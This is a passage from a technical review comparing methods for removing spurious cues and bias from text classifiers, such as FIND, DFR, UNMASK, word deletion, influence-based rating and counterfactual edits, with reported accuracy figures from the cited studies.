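FIND and DFR both leave the hidden features unchanged and refit the final layer. In FIND, people choose which features to switch off, and the refit uses the original data, where gender still predicts occupation. DFR instead refits on balanced data, without anyone inspecting the features. If that data contains equal numbers of men and women among surgeons and among nurses, a pronoun feature doesn't help to predict the label and gets little weight. The balanced examples replace human judgement about which features to switch off, and they also prevent the refit from restoring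 the bias through other features that carry the same gender information.

DFR also switches features off, because it uses the same kind of penalty as Wong and colleagues' sparse final layers. When Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the method on two image datasets in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 65% of the final-layer weights were zero on one dataset and 96% on the other. FIND's users disabled between 20% and 60% of the features.

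DFR can also choose weights that a mask can't. In the earlier example of two mixed features, $a + g$ and $a - g$, disabling either one leaves a gender signal, but weighting them equally cancels it. Balanced data would push the final layer toward equal weights. If all the evidence about surgery is in one feature that also responds to "he", neither method can separate the surgery evidence from gender.

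Le and colleagues make essentially this objection. In one of their datasets, nearly half of the photographs of harmless skin lesions include a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the photographs of cancerous ones do. DFR raised accuracy on cancerous lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. But maps of where individual features respond showed that DFR had kept some mixed features, which responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

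A mixed feature with a large weight doesn't prove that the prediction depends on the patch, because another feature could cancel its effect. Le and colleagues also acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate. The accuracies are stronger evidence that patches still affect predictions. After DFR, the network was 95.8% accurate on harmless lesions with a patch and 77.7% on those without one. On cancerous lesions, it was 98.6% accurate with a patch and 85.8% without. No cancerous lesion originally had a patch, so the researchers had pasted patches into some of the photographs used for retraining and testing. The new final layer may have learned to treat a pasted patch as a sign of cancer, a new spurious cue that the balancing itself would have created.

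### Replacing group labels with a program

DFR's main cost is the group labels, and somebody has to know about a bias before they can label texts for it. Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK to remove both requirements. It has four stages:

1. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might be spurious. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as whether the second of two sentences contains "never" or "no".
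2. A program removes duplicates and faulty code, runs the remaining tests on 5,000 labeled examples, and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. On MultiNLI this reduced 625 candidates to 10, and on CivilComments it reduced 1,695 to 10.
3. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove a pattern without changing their correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls reliably, UNMASK concludes that the classifier uses the pattern.
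4. The code for each confirmed pattern divides the training examples into groups by label and by whether the pattern is present. A program makes these groups equal in size, pools them, and uses them to retrain the classifier.

On MultiNLI, the patterns with the largest effects were forms of word overlap. Removing the strongest of these lowered BERT's probability for "entailment" by 15 percentage points. The pattern with the strongest association in the data, "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, failed the test for both BERT and RoBERTa. But it had only 27 rewritten examples, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. People checked 100 of the accepted rewrites and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

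On CivilComments, retraining the final layer on UNMASK's groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and lowered its average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. Ravuru and Srivastava compare the BERT result with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for hand-labeled groups. UNMASK's automatic groups seem about as good, but the two BERT models started from different scores, and hand labeling gave a slightly larger gain (14.5 points against 12.9).

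Ravuru and Srivastava also tried simpler ways to find the patterns. Using the ten single words most associated with a label gave 64.8%. All ten were insults, so the groups didn't involve identity. Putting the single-word candidates through UNMASK's statistical filter gave 68.2%. UNMASK's advantage depended on the retraining method, though. With a method called product of experts, the single-word list did better than UNMASK's patterns.

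Product of experts also produced UNMASK's best result on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead classifiers that rely on word overlap. A small model first learns to predict the label from the spurious patterns alone. The main network then trains jointly with it, so it gains little by learning what the small model already predicts. Developers use only the main network afterwards. A version that also reweights the groups raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points to 65.0%, where guessing gives 50%. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points. Retraining only BERT's final layer didn't help on this task and lowered its MultiNLI score by 3.4 points. Kirichenko and colleagues had improved worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with the same technique, but they balanced only for negation, while UNMASK pooled groups for nine patterns.

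UNMASK still does not reliably distinguish spurious patterns from legitimate ones. One of its ten patterns on CivilComments was the presence of words such as "idiot" and "stupid", and removing it had the largest effect. An insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, and anyone judging a word cloud of insults would have kept the feature. The measured effects of the identity words are also hard to interpret. By default, the rewrites removed all the patterns in a comment at once, so some of the 43-point effect of religious words could come from deleting an insult in the same comment. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten patterns still passed for BERT.

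The ten patterns included words for six of the eight identities in CivilComments, but not for "male" or "female", so UNMASK would not have provided groups for the kind of bias that FIND was tested on. UNMASK also can't find a cue that nobody could write as a simple test, such as a topic or writing style.

### Direct comparisons

No study appears to have applied both FIND and a remedy that changes the data to the same classifier. Such a comparison would be easy to run on the surgeon and nurse biographies because Bias in Bios includes gender labels. A developer could retrain the final layers of FIND's original networks on biographies balanced by gender, without using crowd workers.

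The closest comparison is in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, which include LEACE, the method that erases a cue's direction from the hidden features. They gave LEACE the same automatically discovered patterns as the balancing methods. On CivilComments, LEACE raised BERT's worst-group accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 71.8% for retraining on balanced groups. For RoBERTa, the figures were 64.6% and 72.1%. On MultiNLI, LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy by about 15 points.

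LEACE did even more damage on film reviews, where the ten patterns were words such as "terrible" and "excellent". UNMASK had found no evidence that the classifier relied on the patterns it could test. Erasing them anyway reduced accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%, while retraining on balanced groups left it at 91.9%. Balancing was much safer when the wrong cue was chosen. These results don't show how FIND would compare, because a person would be very unlikely to reject "terrible" as irrelevant to a film review.

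SHIFT provides another indirect comparison, since it nearly matched training on balanced biographies, but so did word deletion.

If a developer can already name the bias, a data-based remedy is usually the better first choice. Swapping or deleting words requires a short word list, and DFR needs only group labels for a validation set. Disabling features makes more sense when nobody knows which words to list. The table summarises what each method requires. The losses come from different tasks and measures, so they only roughly indicate how much each method reduces performance.

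| Remedy | Must someone know the cue? | Group labels needed | Human work | Overall performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapping | Yes | None | List of word pairs | About 0.01 AUC |
| Adding harmless examples | Yes | None | List of terms and a source of harmless text | 0.001 AUC |
| Deleting gendered words | Yes | None | List of words | Almost none |
| Subsampling or reweighting groups | Yes | Training and validation data | Labeling every text | No comparable figure |
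| Group DRO | Yes | Training and validation data | Labeling every text | 1.4 to 3.2 points of accuracy |
| Just Train Twice | Yes, to choose settings | Validation data | Labeling a validation set | 1.0 to 4.2 points of accuracy |
| DFR | Yes | Validation data | Labeling a validation set | 0.7 to 4.9 points of accuracy |
| UNMASK with DFR | No | None for retraining | None, though someone should check the patterns | 1.6 points of accuracy |
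| Disabling hidden features (FIND) | No | None | 300 answers per network, or one annotator | 1.3 to 4.0 points of macro F1 |

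## Comparative studies: changing the data against overfitting and dataset shift

Gender labels and word lists don't help with a cue like "Keith". Someone first has to notice it by looking at what the trained classifier relies on. FIND's users then switch off a hidden feature, but they could correct the training data instead.

### Deleting words from newsgroup posts

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the experiment closest to FIND's. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to improve a classifier of posts on atheism and Christianity, then tested it on the web pages FIND later used as its Religion dataset. The workers didn't know the web pages existed. Each worker saw ten posts, with the ten words LIME rated most important in each, and marked the words to delete.

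*LIME*, a 2016 blog post about the technique, gives an example of such an explanation. A classifier gave one message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME attributed 0.14 of this to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", both from the message's header. Deleting the two words lowers the probability to about 0.31, as expected from their weights.

In the first round, ten workers each chose words to delete, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each worker's list. Five new workers then examined each of the ten classifiers, which produced 50 more, and a third round produced 250. Three people therefore contributed to each final classifier, together spending just under 11 minutes and deleting about 200 words. Of these words, 174 were each chosen by at least half of the workers, so the workers mostly agreed about which words were irrelevant.

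The choice of posts mattered too. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight of word $j$ in the explanation of post $i$, a program calculates the word's overall importance and the coverage of a set of posts $V$:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|} \qquad c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[\exists i \in V : W_{ij} \neq 0]\, I_j$$

The program then repeatedly adds the post that raises coverage most. A word whose weights sum to 4 adds 2 the first time it appears in an explanation and nothing after that, so the program avoids posts that repeat the same words. Workers who saw randomly chosen posts deleted only 157 words, and their classifiers improved less. Choosing posts this way partly addresses the objection that explanations of single predictions reveal errors only in the examples explained.

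Average accuracy on the web pages rose as workers deleted words, although Ribeiro and colleagues show the gains only in a graph. When they cleaned the data themselves with text-matching rules, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 69.0% on the web pages and fell from 94.0% to 88.6% on newsgroup posts. FIND also raised accuracy on the web pages and lowered it on newsgroup posts.

The sizes of the gains aren't comparable. Ribeiro and colleagues used a support vector machine and measured accuracy, while FIND used convolutional networks and macro F1. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also removed headers and footers before training, so the easiest artifacts were already gone. Their networks started with a macro F1 of 0.731 on the web pages. The support vector machine did little better than guessing, so it had much more room to improve.

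Word deletion does seem to take less human work, since FIND needs 300 answers per network. Another advantage is that new workers see what the classifier relies on after each round of retraining, so they can catch a cue that has replaced a deleted one. Ribeiro and colleagues found that later workers made up for earlier ones who had chosen badly. A second round of FIND would be less informative, because the frozen filters would produce the same word clouds.

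### Sensible edits that don't help

Deleting words that seem irrelevant can also fail to improve a classifier. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 people with machine learning experience to improve a classifier of film reviews. Each person got a classifier trained on 400 reviews, with about 6,460 words and short phrases as features. They went through 56 of the most informative words, deciding whether to keep or remove each one. For each word, they saw the classifier's F1 score with and without it on 100 development reviews set aside for this feedback.

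Average F1 on the development reviews rose from 0.767 to 0.807, but on 2,500 test reviews it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. The edits failed to help on the test reviews, but the fall was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that they did harm. The participants had apparently improved the classifier's fit to the 100 development reviews. Removing a word typically changed the displayed score by four or five points, roughly the effect of classifying four or five of those reviews differently.

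The participants did not simply follow the score. Of the 28.3 words they removed on average, 14.2 had scores that favoured removal, compared with about 13 expected by chance. In a separate experiment with 100 Mechanical Turk workers and invented scores, a word's positive or negative meaning influenced decisions more than its score did.

Common sense about words can also mislead. Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of "problems", which predicts a positive product review. This is probably because satisfied customers write "no problems", but someone who sees the word alone might well delete it.

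Wu and colleagues then simulated such choices with different datasets, learning algorithms and amounts of training data. None of the strategies significantly improved performance on test data. Edits occasionally helped a poor model, such as one with an extreme penalty on its weights, but it still did worse than a good unedited model.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues cite this study to argue against feedback on individual predictions. It supports them only indirectly, because its participants judged words rather than predictions, and each decision changed the model for every review. The warning also applies to FIND's workers, who judge each word cloud without seeing the others. However, these workers never see a score, so they can't overfit to one.

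The study is also compatible with the newsgroup experiment. Wu and colleagues drew their development and test reviews from the same collection, so an accidental cue common in that collection would help on both. Ribeiro and colleagues tested on web pages, where the names and headers were useless. FIND's results fit the same explanation. Its clearest gain came on those web pages, while its gain was doubtful on Yelp, where the training and test reviews came from the same source.

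### Turning corrections into training examples

Deleting a word removes it from every text, including those in which it is relevant. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) propose a less drastic method called CAIPI. It selects a text that the classifier labels with low confidence and shows the user the predicted label and a LIME explanation. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation contains irrelevant words, the user marks them. For each marked word, a program adds copies of the text to the training data, keeping the label but replacing that word.

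The copies push the classifier to ignore the word. Suppose that a linear classifier with weights $\mathbf{w}$ gives two copies, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_1$ and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_2$, the same score because both lie exactly at the required distance from the class boundary. Then

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{x}}_1 = \mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{x}}_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbf{w}\cdot(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_1-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_2)=0$$

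If the copies differ only in whether they contain "Keith", the weight of "Keith" must be zero.

In their clearest test, Teso and Kersting added a small patch to pictures of clothing. The patch's shade depended on the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network reached 48% accuracy on the test pictures. Adding one copy of each training picture with a randomised patch raised this to 82%. However, a program made all the corrections and knew exactly where each patch was, so the test shows what perfect feedback could achieve.

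The effect of corrections also depends on the model. Teso and Kersting made a set of small coloured images in which two rules always gave the same label, then simulated a user who accepted only one. The corrections steered a classifier toward that rule when its penalty drove unneeded weights to zero. They had little effect on a classifier that penalised squared weights, which tends to spread weight over redundant features.

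For text, Teso and Kersting used the same two newsgroups as FIND, again with simulated corrections. Over time, the classifier's explanations included more of the words counted as relevant. But a feature-selection program had chosen those words, about a fifth of the vocabulary, so a prolific poster's name could have counted as relevant. They also tested only on other newsgroup posts, so their results don't show whether CAIPI helps with dataset shift. *LIMEADE* (2020) describes a related method that turns a user's advice about words or other understandable features into artificial training examples.

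A developer can also change the training objective without changing the examples. *XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) lets users mark words that should matter more or less, then retrains the model with a penalty for the difference between these marks and the model's own word importances. The researchers trained a language model on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and tested it on longer reviews from other sources. The table shows accuracy with two forms of the penalty.

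| Penalty | SST | Amazon products | Yelp restaurants | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| Squared difference | 94.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 94.5 |
| Absolute difference | 94.0 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |

Most of these gains are far larger than FIND's gain of about half a point on new kinds of product review. But the feedback came from words that annotators had already marked in SST, which is much more detailed than votes on 30 word clouds. For hate speech, Lee and colleagues simulated a user who marked the names of groups as irrelevant, with mixed results. On one new dataset, accuracy changed from 64.5% to between 59.3% and 67.9%, depending on the form of the penalty and the training examples it covered.

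### Rating influential examples

*HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) lets a person judge whole training examples to correct a classifier's mistakes about the relationship between two sentences, such as BERT's reliance on word overlap in natural language inference. Marking words is not enough to correct these mistakes.

HILDIF uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss on one example would change if another example counted for more in training. For a training example $z$ and a validation example $x$, the usual estimate is

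$$I(z,x) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means that giving $z$ more weight should reduce the error on $x$. The exact calculation requires a great deal of computation, so HILDIF uses a faster approximation, which took about seven minutes for each validation example.

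The user sees a validation example beside the training examples with the most negative influence and rates each pair from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar), where "similar" means that the two share a misleading pattern. For each point of a training example's rating, a program makes ten new versions of the example by substituting synonyms or translating the text into another language and back. It then trains the classifier further on these versions. Even an example rated "very different" gets ten versions, so the ratings change the proportions of the training examples but exclude none.

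Zylberajch and colleagues tested HILDIF with one expert user, five validation examples and 20 influential examples for each validation example. They trained BERT on MultiNLI and tested it on HANS, which has three types of misleading sentence pairs. The second sentence reuses words from the first in any order, repeats consecutive words from it, or repeats a complete grammatical part of it. The table shows accuracy on pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, where guessing would give 50%.

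| Validation examples | Human ratings | Reused words | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BERT) | No | 1.0 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| Chosen by hand | Yes | 20.8 | 18.8 | 41.6 |
| Chosen by hand | No | 3.8 | 4.0 | 32.3 |
| Chosen at random | Yes | 2.1 | 4.2 | 19.2 |
| Chosen at random | No | 2.4 | 3.9 | 17.0 |

One hundred ratings clearly improved accuracy on these pairs, but the classifier still got most of them wrong. Accuracy fell by up to eight points on pairs in which the second sentence does follow from the first, but rose from about 51% to 61% over all of HANS.

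The ratings helped much less when the researchers picked the validation examples at random, because most of the resulting pairs were hard to compare. HILDIF therefore works best when somebody already knows what mistake the model makes and can find examples of it. FIND's workers didn't need to know this in advance, but FIND can't yet handle pairs of sentences.

### Predicting which words are spurious

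People can also label a few hundred words and let a program judge the rest. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, first train an ordinary classifier and list the words with the largest weights. For each sentence $s$ that contains a given word $w$, a program finds the sentence $s^*$ that has a different word in the most similar context. It then averages the differences between their labels, which are 1 or −1:

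$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s:\,w\in s}(y_s-y_{s^*})$$

In one of their pairs, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive review and "it's rare to see a movie that" from a negative one, so "refreshing" scores 1 − (−1) = 2. In another pair, "under the direction of" precedes "spielberg" in one positive review and "kevin" in another, so "spielberg" scores 0. This score comes close to measuring whether a word is necessary for the label.

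A close match isn't always available, so the average alone is unreliable. Wang and Culotta combine the average with measures of how similar the matched contexts are and train a second classifier on words that people labeled as spurious or genuine. Their two annotators agreed on 96% of the words. In tests on film reviews, book reviews, online comments and tweets, the word classifier's AUC ranged from 0.657 to 0.823. When they trained it on one dataset and applied it to another for the same kind of task, the AUC ranged from 0.699 to 0.744, so a developer may not need to label any words in the new dataset.

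They then deleted the words most likely to be spurious. On sentences where these words pointed to the wrong label, performance rose by up to 20% for film reviews and 30% for book reviews. On sentences where they pointed to the right label, it fell by about 20%. Overall performance declined because the test data contained more sentences from the second group. Deleting such words therefore makes sense only if the correlation is likely to change or if mistakes on the first group matter more.

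For film reviews, deleting words in the predicted order worked much better than deleting them in random order. But the method handles only single words, and it learns from labels that a person assigned without looking at how a word was used in each sentence.

### Rewriting texts to change the label

An editor can leave a spurious cue in place and change the evidence around it, instead of removing the cue. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) had people make the smallest edits that would change a document's label. An editor might change "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" to "Spielberg's new film is dull". Wang and Culotta note that classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply on the edited documents, which showed that the classifiers depended on spurious cues. If a developer trains on both versions, "Spielberg"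 appears equally often with each label and no longer predicts either.

For the same reason, training on edited reviews can make a classifier ignore genuine evidence. Suppose that a review has two genuine signals, $r_1$ and $r_2$, each equal to the label (1 or −1) plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Least-squares training on the original reviews gives each signal a weight of 1/3. Suppose editors then reverse each review's label by flipping $r_1$ and leaving $r_2$ alone. Over the original and edited reviews together, $r_2$ has no correlation with the label or with $r_1$, so training gives $r_1$ a weight of 1/2 and $r_2$ a weight of 0. On new reviews that contain only the second signal, the original classifier would be right about 84% of the time if the noise is normally distributed, but the new one would do no better than chance.

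Joshi and He (2022) found in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that edits can keep a classifier from learning genuine evidence that the editors didn't change, and can even strengthen existing spurious correlations. Editors therefore need to change many kinds of evidence, which is hard when they are asked to make the smallest possible edit.

Such data is also expensive to collect, according to Lee and colleagues, who point out that its creators need to understand the biases in advance. Language models, which UNMASK already uses for its rewrites, have made the writing much cheaper, but the lower cost doesn't make the edits more varied. A language model that always replaces the most obvious adjective would cause the same problem as a person who does.

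### More data or different data

Labeling more texts is often a better remedy for overfitting than any of these corrections. In the FIND experiments, enlarging the training set helped with restaurant reviews more than disabling features did, even though the training set contained only clothing reviews. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, cite a study in which annotators took twice as long to label a text and mark the relevant words as to label it alone. To justify that time, an explanation has to improve the model about as much as a second labeled text would. In some studies it did, but Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no research that compared different ways of using explanations.

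More data from the same source won't correct dataset shift, because Keith will have written some of the new posts too. A developer needs texts from the setting where the classifier will be used, or at least from several different sources. Such texts can be easy to find. Ribeiro and colleagues took web pages from DMOZ, a directory that sorted websites by subject, and from lists people had compiled, so the pages were already labelled. They used the pages for testing, but a developer could have trained on some of them.

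Human judgement is more valuable when no such texts exist, or when nobody knows where the classifier will be used. Hartmann and Sonntag likewise consider explanations most relevant to new kinds of text when a developer can't get more annotations. If the cues are names or header words, deleting them is the simplest option and requires only people who can read the explanations. HILDIF suits a known mistake that involves whole sentences. A cue such as "my 3 year old" is harder to remove by deleting words, because "year" and "old" can be relevant in other reviews. Switching off a hidden feature that responds to the whole phrase is more precise.
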